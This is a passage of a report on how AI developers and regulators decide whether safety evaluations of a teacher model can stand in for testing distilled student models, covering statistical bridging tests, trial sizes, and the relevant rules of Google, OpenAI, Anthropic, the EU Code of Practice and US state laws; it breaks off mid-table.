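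A developer that has fully evaluated several earlier models can check which cheap tests ranked them correctly, but a check on only a handful of models can easily mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two agent-safety benchmarks seemed to rank seven models in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02. Models from one family also add less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they share data and methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that removed redundant models from a leaderboard, reducing it from 3,862 models to 591.

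*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written or simulated biology tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. No published study seems to have established which cheap tests predict uplift in trials with participants, so the choice of biology tests still depends largely on expert judgement.

### Predicting a result from general benchmarks

A developer with few earlier models of its own can use published scores for other companies' models. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted a small number of underlying abilities to about 100 public models and predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses only one underlying ability:

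score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Suppose a hacking benchmark has D = 2.4 and α = 3. A teacher with C = 2.5 should then score 57%, and a student with C = 2.3 should score 43%.

The fit covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure performance on long tasks. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would have.

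How well a single number summarizes a model's results depends on the tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one component accounted for 95% of the variance across 23 tasks, though with only ten models. The figure was 79% for the economic benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 55% across the five groups of agent benchmarks in *Messier* (2026), which range from programming to office work. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. A developer should therefore prefer bridging tests from the same field as the threat.

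In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to predict scores on expensive agent benchmarks from 100 cheap test items drawn from 19 non-agent benchmarks. They chose some items because scores on them closely tracked the agent scores, and others because they also captured broad differences between models. They then used a regression to predict a model's agent score from its answers. To test the method, they left out one of 14 models at a time, chose the items and fitted the regression using the rest, and predicted the missing model's score.

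| Agent benchmark | Average error, points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research with web and tools) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

The average error of 3.8 points is impressive for about a hundredth of the cost, but a safety decision depends on the larger errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, a developer has to add about 8 points to the predicted score, or 12 on GAIA, to be 95% confident that the true score is no higher than the total. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error but ranked the models least accurately, probably because the models' scores were close together.

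Some of the chosen items had little obvious connection to the task. Of the 100 items chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 involved images, although the benchmark contains only text. Song and colleagues explain that these items separated the leading models best, since most of the models could already write and edit code. A student distilled mainly for programming could lose visual ability but keep its coding ability, and the method would then predict too low a score. An underestimate like this could lead a developer to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for models trained differently from those used in the fit, and none of their four targets measures a dangerous capability.

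*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) comes closer, because it applied a similar approach to Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, as well as to SWE-bench Verified. Its predictions depended heavily on elicitation. For early 2026, it forecast a success rate on SWE-bench Verified of 55% with weak elicitation and 85% with strong.

Knowing which models a model was made from can also improve predictions of its results. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, studied 2,934 public models, many of them made by fine-tuning or merging others. Their method estimates a profile for each model and penalises large differences between that profile and those of the models it was made from. This raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7–10 percentage points. As few as ten marked answers from a new model were enough for predictions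 nearly as good as the best.

The study didn't include distilled students, and a student that starts from another company's weights may resemble its teacher much less than a fine-tuned copy resembles its parent. The method also has a drawback for safety. It pulls the child's estimate towards the parent's, so it will tend to understate an unusual strength that the child has gained, especially with only a few marked answers.

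### Whether distilled models fall off the line

If the hacking student with a predicted score of 43% scored 55%, it would be 12 points above the fitted line. A developer would want to know whether distilled models regularly score above or below it. No published study seems to have tested this for distilled models as a group, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. Epoch AI placed GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini among the five models with the weakest agent skills relative to their general ability. The other three were GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4o, so the pattern probably has more to do with how OpenAI trained its models in general than with their size. Labels such as "Flash" and "mini" also don't establish that a model was distilled.

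Open-weight models provide another comparison, though many aren't distilled either. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks that take many steps to attack. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. It suggests developers may have trained on public test data or tuned their models to the tests.

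If students behave in the same way, public scores and short tests will overstate what they can do in a long attack, so relying on them would lead to too much testing. A developer shouldn't count on this for a student with special training in the risky field, but it can compare its earlier students' scores with their predictions. If two earlier students scored 5 points above their predictions on hacking, the next prediction needs at least 5 points added.

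### Equal elicitation effort

A scaffold tuned to the teacher may not suit the student, so evaluators should tune the set-up for each model separately, with equal engineering hours and computing budgets, on practice items that aren't in the test. They then fix both set-ups before the real run. If the attacker is limited by money, the evaluators also need a second comparison in which the student gets as many attempts as the money spent on the teacher's attempts would buy.

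Evaluators should use versions of both models that don't refuse. If they can't, the cautious way to estimate how far the student might be ahead is to count the student's refusals as successes and the teacher's as failures. To get an upper bound for the teacher itself, they still need to count its refusals as successes.

Both models should also run on the same hardware and software where possible. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors can make one model give different answers on different machines, or even in different batches, with the temperature set to zero. It cites work in which reasoning models' accuracy shifted by up to 9% without any change to the model. Running each item several times makes such shifts visible.

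### Comparing item by item

Suppose both models attempt the same 200 items, with these results:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 90 | 30 |
| Teacher wrong | 14 | 66 |

The teacher scores 60% and the student 52%. Only the 44 items on which they disagree contribute to the difference. Let n_T be the number that only the teacher solved, n_S the number that only the student solved, and N the total. The student's estimated advantage and its standard error are

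d = (n_S − n_T) / N = (14 − 30) / 200 = −8 points

SE = √{[(n_S + n_T)/N − d²] / N} ≈ 3.3 points

The one-sided 95% upper bound is −8 + 1.645 × 3.3, or about −2.6, so the developer can be 95% confident that the student is at least 2.6 points worse on items of this kind. If the developer treated the scores as coming from two unrelated sets of items, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the upper bound would be just above zero, so the developer could not conclude that the student was worse at all.

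Kübler and colleagues use an exact version of this comparison, based on a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 30 or more heads in 44 tosses is about 1.1%. Kübler and colleagues report that, with enough items, the method can detect drops of 0.3 percentage points. They used it to confirm a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

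Compressed copies usually disagree with the original on about 10% of items, while the student in the example disagrees with its teacher on 22%. More disagreement makes the difference harder to measure. The chance of detecting a true deficit δ with a one-sided 5% test is approximately

power = Φ(δ · √(N/f) − 1.645)

where f is the share of items on which the models disagree and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 items and f = 22%, the test would detect a true deficit of 8 points 78% of the time and one of 4 points only 33% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the 4-point deficit would take about 850 items.

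Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping items on which the two models are unlikely to disagree, and cut one large benchmark almost in half this way. This saves money, but scores on the remaining items no longer measure ordinary accuracy. Safety evaluators may also want to keep very hard items that both models currently fail, because it would be a warning sign if the student began to solve them.

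### The items on which the student is ahead

We can't tell from the average why the student solved 14 items that the teacher missed. Chance may explain many of them, or the student may really be better at something. The teacher may also have refused to answer some of them or answered in a format that the marking program couldn't read, which would suggest that its full evaluation understated its ability too.

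Evaluators can check whether chance explains the student's 14 wins by running both models several more times on all 44 disagreements and judging only the new runs. The original runs can't count again, because evaluators selected those 14 items for being ones the student solved and the teacher didn't. If the student solves an item in five out of five new runs and the teacher solves it in none, chance is an unlikely explanation.

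The developer should then sort the items by the ability they test. Suppose 20 of the 200 items test whether a model can recover from a failed exploit, and that these include nine of the 14 items only the student passed and one of the 30 only the teacher passed. The student is then 40 percentage points ahead at recovery and 13 points behind on everything else. If failed exploits were what stopped the teacher in its full evaluation, the student could do better than the teacher at the whole attack despite its lower overall score on the items. The developer would have to run the full evaluation on the student.

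### The margin that triggers full testing

In the earlier examples, the teacher's upper bound was 14% and the threshold was 20%, so the student could score up to 6 points higher than that bound on the risky task without exceeding the threshold. To convert a difference on the bridging test into points on the risky task, the developer needs earlier models' scores on both.

Suppose that, on those models, 10 extra points on the bridging test corresponded to 5 extra points on the risky task, and that 95% of results were no more than 8 points above the prediction. The student scores at least 2.6 points lower than its teacher on the bridging test, which converts to at least 1.3 points lower on the risky task. After adding 8 points for prediction error, the student could be up to 6.7 points better than its teacher on the risky task. That is more than 6, so the developer runs the full test. With 800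 items and the same proportions of wins and losses, the upper bound on the bridging test difference would be −5.3 points and the upper bound on the risky task difference would be 5.3, so the student would narrowly pass.

The calculation combines 95% bounds for the teacher's result, the comparison and the prediction, so the guaranteed confidence is only 85%. A developer that wants 95% overall could use a bound of about 98.3% for each, which would need a wider margin or more data.

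Requiring the student to be clearly worse at every listed ability is safer than relying on the average, but it sends many harmless students to full testing. Suppose there are five abilities with 200 items each, and the student is truly 8 points worse at each ability. It has a 78% chance of passing each comparison but, if the comparisons are independent, only a 29% chance of passing all five. Using about 370 items per ability would raise that to 77% and still be far cheaper than a study with participants.

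If no earlier results link the bridging test to the risky task, the developer can't calculate the margin. It can then carry the result over only if the teacher failed by a wide margin and the student is clearly weaker at every relevant ability. Otherwise it has to test the student on the risky task itself.

### When no attempt succeeds

Direct tests of dangerous tasks often produce no successes. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

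p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this is close to 3/n.

| Attempts | Upper bound with no successes | Upper bound with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |

With a threshold of 20%, a single success in 20 attempts stops the student from passing. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

The bound applies to a single attempt, so it has to be much lower if the attacker can try repeatedly. To show that an attacker with 20 attempts has less than a 20% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator needs a bound of about 1.1% per attempt, which takes 269 attempts without a success.

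Repeating the same few tasks doesn't produce independent evidence about tasks in general. If an evaluator runs ten tasks six times each and all 60 attempts fail, the formula gives a bound of 4.9%. But if the model either always or never solves a given task, the evaluator effectively has only ten results, and the bound is 26%. An evaluator usually learns more from new tasks than from extra runs of old ones.

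When both models score zero, the scores don't show which is weaker. A teacher that fails at the last of ten steps gets the same score as a student that fails at the first. Evaluators who expect zeros should also record how far each attempt got, so that they can compare the models on individual steps.

### A small follow-up trial with participants

When the threat depends on what people can do with a model's help, a bridging test on the models alone may not be enough. A follow-up trial with human participants can still be much smaller than the original if it is limited to a narrow question.

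Suppose the policy sets its threshold at a 20% success rate among novices. The developer recruits 40 people from the same population as in the teacher's trial, gives them the student and the same task, and decides in advance that the student passes if at most three of them succeed. Three successes out of 40 give a one-sided upper bound of about 18%, while four would give a bound above 20%. If the true success rate is 5%, the student has an 86% chance of passing. At a true rate of 10%, which is still safe under the policy, the chance is only 42%, so a larger trial would be better.

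If the threshold is a difference from internet search, the trial also needs a control group. If the developer wants to compare the student directly with its teacher, it needs a teacher group, because today's participants may use AI more skilfully than those in the original trial did. To show that people do at most m better with the student than with the teacher, each group needs approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · [p_T(1 − p_T) + p_S(1 − p_S)] / (m + p_T − p_S)²

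where p_T and p_S are the true success rates with the teacher and the student. The first two numbers correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion. With a margin of 10 points, the formula gives:

| What the developer wants to show | True rate with teacher | True rate with student | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student at most 10 points better | 30% | 20% | 58 |
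| Student at most 10 points better | 30% | 30% | 260 |
| Student within 10 points either way | 30% | 30% | 360 |

The last row uses 1.28 instead of 0.84 because the data have to rule out a large difference in both directions. A trial is feasible when the student is much less helpful than its teacher, but needs many more people when the two are about equal. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. That level would raise the sample for the one-sided comparison in the second row from 260 people per group to about 490.

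Finding no significant difference in a trial with 20 people per group can't establish that the models are equivalent, or even that the student isn't much more helpful. Suppose six people succeed in each group, so both success rates are 30%. The estimated difference is zero, but its standard error is 14.5 points, and the one-sided upper bound is about 24 points. The results are therefore compatible with a student that raises the success rate from 30% to more than 50%. A trial of this size would detect a true rise from 30% to 50% only a little more than a third of the time.

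Rare successes are also easy to miss. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a reasonable starting point for detecting success that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and raising that chance to 95% requires 299 people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks researchers to state what a trial did and did not have the power to show.

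That standard also warns that members of a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, which would make the model under test look less helpful than it is. The 40-person trial has no control group, so outside help would probably raise the success rate and make the student model look more dangerous. That could lead to unnecessary safeguards, but it would be unlikely to make a dangerous student model look safe.

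## What safety frameworks and law allow

Whether a developer has to run any of these tests on a student depends on the developer's own safety framework and, in some places, on the law. Most of these rules let a developer rely on an earlier model's result, but under different conditions. Google looks for a material improvement since its last full assessment, while OpenAI looks for an unexpected improvement. The EU's Code of Practice requires a comparison on every relevant benchmark.

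### Google's two-part test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) commits the company to a "critical capability assessment" before it first releases a new frontier model externally. The assessment uses threat-specific tests to estimate how close the model is to each critical level. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which mark a risk of significant rather than severe harm, so in some areas a student model can now reach a tracked level without reaching a critical one.

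A later version of the same model needs a new assessment only if both of these are true:

1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes that this improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

In the terms of the upper-bound inference, the first part is about whether d is large, and the second is about whether b + d might reach t. A version that had improved only at translation could meet the first condition but not the second.

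Google judges the first part with a "material capability change assessment", which it carries out on various checkpoints (saved states of a model) after a round of later-stage training. The assessment covers the model's provenance, size, modality and performance on general benchmarks. For the second part, Google may also run lighter versions of its threat-specific tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that the model is still below the critical and tracked levels.

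This evidence is easy to collect, but none of the four items in the first part measures a dangerous capability. Provenance shows which teachers and training runs contributed to a model, and a new modality may create a new threat scenario. Size is a poor predictor of skills a student was trained on, and general benchmarks can miss a gain in a single field, as in the ReAD experiments. A student trained specifically in hacking could therefore look unchanged in the first part, and Google would have no reason to go on to the second.

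Google compares each version with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, not with the latest release. This strengthens the test because it counts gains that accumulate over several updates. If five successive updates each gain 3 points, the fifth version is 15 points above the assessed checkpoint, even though each step looks small. Alert thresholds add protection between assessments.

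It is less clear whether the two-part test applies to a distilled student. Google treats versions as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A quantised or fine-tuned copy fits that description. A student with newly trained weights had its own training run, so it looks more like a new model, though a developer could argue that its abilities stem from the teacher's run. The classification matters because a new frontier model gets the full assessment regardless of its benchmark scores.

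A new model may also fall outside the frontier category, which covers models whose general reasoning and agent abilities are close to or above those of Google's other models. Google says only that it "may" assess non-frontier models for material capability changes. Leaving this assessment optional is reasonable when a student is far behind its teacher at everything, but riskier when the student is weaker overall and has caught up in a dangerous field. The framework gives no number for a "material" change, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

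### OpenAI's presumption about distilled models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the associated risks. Its examples include incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

According to a footnote in the framework, if OpenAI has determined that a model does not cross the High threshold, models that it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This turns the upper-bound inference into a presumption, with d taken to be small until there is reason to think otherwise. But the framework doesn't specify a minimum test for detecting such an increase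 in a distilled model. Ordinary product benchmarks would probably show a large gain in programming but could easily miss one in troubleshooting virology experiments.

The presumption is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own view of testing. OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to elicit a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because prompting methods and scaffolds keep improving. Yet under the footnote, the teacher's result can serve as a ceiling for its students. The two positions are compatible only if the teacher was far enough below High to leave room for gains from better elicitation later. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it sets no margin for distilled models.

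The footnote covers only students of a teacher that was below High. Students of a High teacher fall under the general rule, which requires no new assessment if an existing safeguards report already addresses the student's risks. A change in how people can use a model may bring it back under the framework even if its abilities are the same. OpenAI's examples are fine-tuning access and the release of weights, when these make the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. This would often be true of an open-weight student of a hosted teacher.

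Models covered by the framework go through "Scalable Evaluations", automated tests with cut-off scores set in advance. OpenAI requires these tests to use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it envisages fine-tuning the model if the weights will be released. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, then reviews the results. If the scores are below the cut-offs, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold, or it may ask for a "Deep Dive", which can include expert red-teaming, outside evaluations or laboratory studies.

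OpenAI also uses Deep Dives periodically to check that the automated tests are measuring the right thing. This is similar to a bridging test, since an expensive study of some models establishes how to interpret a cheap test of the rest. That interpretation may not hold for every student model, however. A laboratory study with a large general model can show that a question set is a good warning sign for models of that kind, but it is much weaker evidence about a small model trained to use laboratory software, which might help people in ways the questions don't measure.

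OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with frontier AI laws in California and the EU. Its sections on assessing and reducing risk contain no separate rule for distilled models. Every model in scope goes through automated tests before deployment. The scope depends on legal thresholds for training computation, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not use. A distilled model covered by the footnote's presumption would still need automated tests if it were large enough to fall under those laws.

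Anthropic has at times set numerical triggers for a full assessment. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force when it released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 required one for a model "notably more capable" than the last model assessed. That meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky fields. Effective compute combines training computation with improvements in methods. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered an assessment, which limited how long the company could rely on an old result. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these figures no longer bind the company, but they show how a developer can define a material change.

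### The EU's conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's rule, which comes from the Code of Practice, is the most detailed. Developers can follow the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, or show it another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later.

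The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, allows a developer to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
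- The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for others if the developer has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three more:

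- After identifying the possible risks, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
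- No known difference between the models, for instance in their architecture, tools or safeguards, could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The developer must add a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. If the reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

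These conditions match three of the four premises behind the upper-bound inference: the threat scenario, the abilities the task needs, and the conditions of use. The fourth is that evaluators brought out the reference model's best performance. A full assessment under the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, and evaluators may never have tested it that thoroughly. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so this gap should matter less with time.

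### What the status removes

A developer gains relief from five duties, most of which concern outside scrutiny:

| Duty | For other models | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | Required unless the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator | Not required |
| Free access for external evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required |
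| Report updates at least every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the status covers every identified systemic risk |
| Published summary of the model's safety report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Published summary of the developer's safety framework | Required where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not required if all the developer's models have the status |

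The developer still has to identify and analyse the risks itself, monitor the model after release, report serious incidents and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. The exemptions do not cover its own model evaluations, although Samwald and colleagues let developers avoid repeating earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A developer that used the status to skip all testing would fail the benchmark condition.

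### How broad the clause is

Earlier wording tied the relief more closely to a model's origins. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) called for risk analysis to take "safe originator models" into account and let a developer skip outside assessment if a model "can be deemed sufficiently safe". The European Commission's release notice, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), opened a last round of consultation. METR's sample frameworks reflect the change in wording. One has a section on "Safely derived models", while the August 2025 version has one on "Similarly safe or safer models".

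The final clause does not require the new model to derive from the reference model, which could be a sibling or another company's model whose weights and documentation the developer has. The developer therefore does not have to prove that distillation took place. The status can rest entirely on the comparison, without the argument that a student learned what it knows from a weaker or equally capable teacher.

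The main objection to the clause is that the developer chooses the reference model and the benchmarks, and also decides which differences are negligible, minor or material. A favourable decision then removes the outside evaluator who might have disagreed. The AI Office receives the justification, but the public may never see a summary of it. Lightweight benchmarks are also weak evidence about some of the risks. For example, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed far more in how much they helped people plan a weapon than one would expect from their scores on virology tasks.

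Small differences could also add up. A model with the status will usually have gone through a reduced form of the full process, and the text doesn't expressly prevent it from becoming the reference for the next model. If each new model were 1 point better than its reference, which a developer might call negligible, the tenth would be 10 points better than the original. The AI Office could object that the safety margin ought to prevent this. Google's test avoids it by always comparing new models with the last fully assessed checkpoint.

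There is still a good case for the clause. Commenting on the third draft in *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face welcomed the corresponding measure because it avoided duplicated work on derived models. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that Samwald and colleagues provide for developers who can't find any. If every slightly weaker model needed its own external evaluation, evaluators would have less time for the models most likely to be dangerous. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's drafters acknowledged that it had required "difficult trade-offs".

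The conditions are also stricter than "similarly safe" might suggest. A higher score on a single relevant benchmark can disqualify a model regardless of its average, and the developer must justify the status separately for each risk. The clause therefore works best for risks with good automated tests, such as some kinds of hacking, and worst for risks that depend on how much a model helps people. Having an outside evaluator review only the choice of benchmarks and the comparison would address much of the objection and cost much less than a full external evaluation.

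### Which distilled models the laws cover

Before any of these conditions matter, the law has to apply to the student in the first place. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's safety and security duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A student with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 7% of the threshold. Its teacher could be well above it. Much therefore depends on whether regulators count only the student's own training or also some of the computation that went into the teacher and its outputs.

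California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. The definition doesn't mention distillation. The total for a fine-tuned version of a covered model includes the original's computation, and the total for a pruned and retrained version probably does too. A student trained from scratch on a covered model's answers is not obviously a modification of that model, so it seems to fall outside the definition unless its own training exceeds the threshold.

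The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this gap by also covering a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so its final scope may differ from the June version.

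New York's wording addresses a gap in pure computation thresholds. These thresholds work reasonably well for models trained from scratch, because more computation usually produces more ability. Distillation weakens that relation, since a student can gain abilities from its teacher using a small fraction of the computation originally needed to develop them. But a rule that covered every distilled model would burden developers of thousands of harmless small ones, which is presumably why New York's legislators added a minimum cost.

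### One student under each rule

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a reference model and found it below every threshold. The developer then distils a student model that scores 5 points lower on knowledge tests and 6 points higher on agent tasks, some of which involve hacking. If both groups of tests count equally, the student's average is only half a point higher.

| Rule | What decides the outcome | Likely outcome |
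|---|---|---|
| Google | Whether the student is a new frontier model or a version of the reference | Full assessment if it is new. If it is a version, only if the agent gain undermines the earlier reasoning |
| OpenAI | Whether the gain is significant and gives the student a plausible chance of reaching High | Automated tests if so, otherwise no additional measures |
| EU Code, if the student is in scope | Whether any relevant benchmark score is higher | No relief for cyberattacks, possible relief for some other risks |
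| California's SB 53 | How much computation went into training | The scores make no difference to coverage |

Under Google's framework, the student's agent score suggests that it is a frontier model, because the framework's definition of the frontier refers to agent abilities. If the student also counts as a new model, it gets the full assessment. If it counts as a version of the reference model, the result depends on why the reference was acceptable. If the reference had enough hacking knowledge but kept failing at long operations, it would be a poor basis for judging the student, which is better at those operations. If the reference was far below the critical level in every respect, Google could reasonably decide that the student's 6-point gain made no difference.

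If the developer trained the student to use tools, a gain on agent tasks would be significant but hardly "unexpected", so OpenAI's example of distilled models with unexpected increases would not literally apply. The general rule still would, because it covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. The footnote's presumption also no longer holds if there is any significant increase, expected or not. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. A sensible reading would put this student through the automated cyber tests, while its lower knowledge scores would support relying on the reference for biology.

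Even in biology, though, knowledge tests may not be enough. OpenAI's biological evaluations also test whether a model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. A student with better agent skills could improve on these tests while remembering less biology. Under the EU Code, the developer would also have to decide whether agent tasks are "relevant" to biological risk. If they are, the student's higher score counts against it under the Code too.

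For cyberattacks, the EU rule is the clearest. A 6-point gain on a relevant benchmark is hard to call negligible, so the developer would have to arrange an external evaluation unless it could show that the gain was minor and did not materially increase the risk. It also could not use the status to stop updating its report every six months, because that exemption requires the status for every identified risk.

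The developer might reply that the gain is only noise. With 200 agent tasks and the two models disagreeing on 22% of them, the 95% interval for a 6-point advantage runs from about −0.4 to 12.4 points, so chance could explain it. The EU Code requires the developer to allow for such measurement error with a wider safety margin. Google's two-part test and OpenAI's footnote contain no such instruction for a doubtful gain. In its legal framework, however, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did. Running more agent tasks would settle the question at little expense. With 1,000 tasks, the same result would put the advantage between about 3 and 9 points.

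## How developers have carried results over

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all released small models that were weaker than a tested model in some ways and stronger in others. Google's decisions are the easiest to follow because it released several small Gemini models within ten months and briefly justified its decision in each model card.

| Model | Released | Reference model | Google's reason for relying on it | Direct tests that the card mentions |
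|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 3 Pro | Flash is less capable | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the framework's areas | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | Same | Cyber |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | 3.1 Pro | Same | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | – | All areas |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | 3.7 Flash | No material increase in the framework's areas | None |

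Google DeepMind's reason for carrying results over from Pro to Flash changed as the Flash models improved. In December, it could argue that Flash was weaker than Pro, which would make d in the upper-bound inference zero or negative. By May, it claimed only that 3.5 Flash had no "material increases in performance" over 3.1 Pro in the areas its safety framework covers. That claim allows for a small positive d.

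### What Google tested on the larger models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests behind the first of these decisions. In cybersecurity, the company gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each cover a single step, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, so the company placed it above the alert threshold but below the critical level. Because there were only 13 of these challenges, the model could still be able to solve up to about 21% of similar ones, assuming the 13 are a fair sample.

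To evaluate Gemini 3 Pro's biological and chemical weapons risks, Google DeepMind used question sets, expert red-teaming and outside testers. It also considered preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which novices used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The description fits the 153-participant trial by Hong and colleagues. Google DeepMind called the results a useful signal, but results from a weaker model can't show the most that Gemini 3 Pro can do.

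The company had already carried over some of the reference results once. It ran its weapons tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, checked that the final version had not changed materially, and did limited extra testing as a precaution. A month later, it extended the results from the earlier version to a third model, Gemini 3 Flash.

In February 2026, Google repeated the full evaluation on its next large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the tests concentrated on Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation on each answer. The model stayed below every alert threshold except the one for cyber. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches a human-written solution, it averaged 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. That was below the alert threshold, which Google didn't publish.

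### Flash compared with its reference model

The table compares 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro on the benchmarks Google published. The scores for 3.6 Flash come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it covers | 3.1 Pro | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
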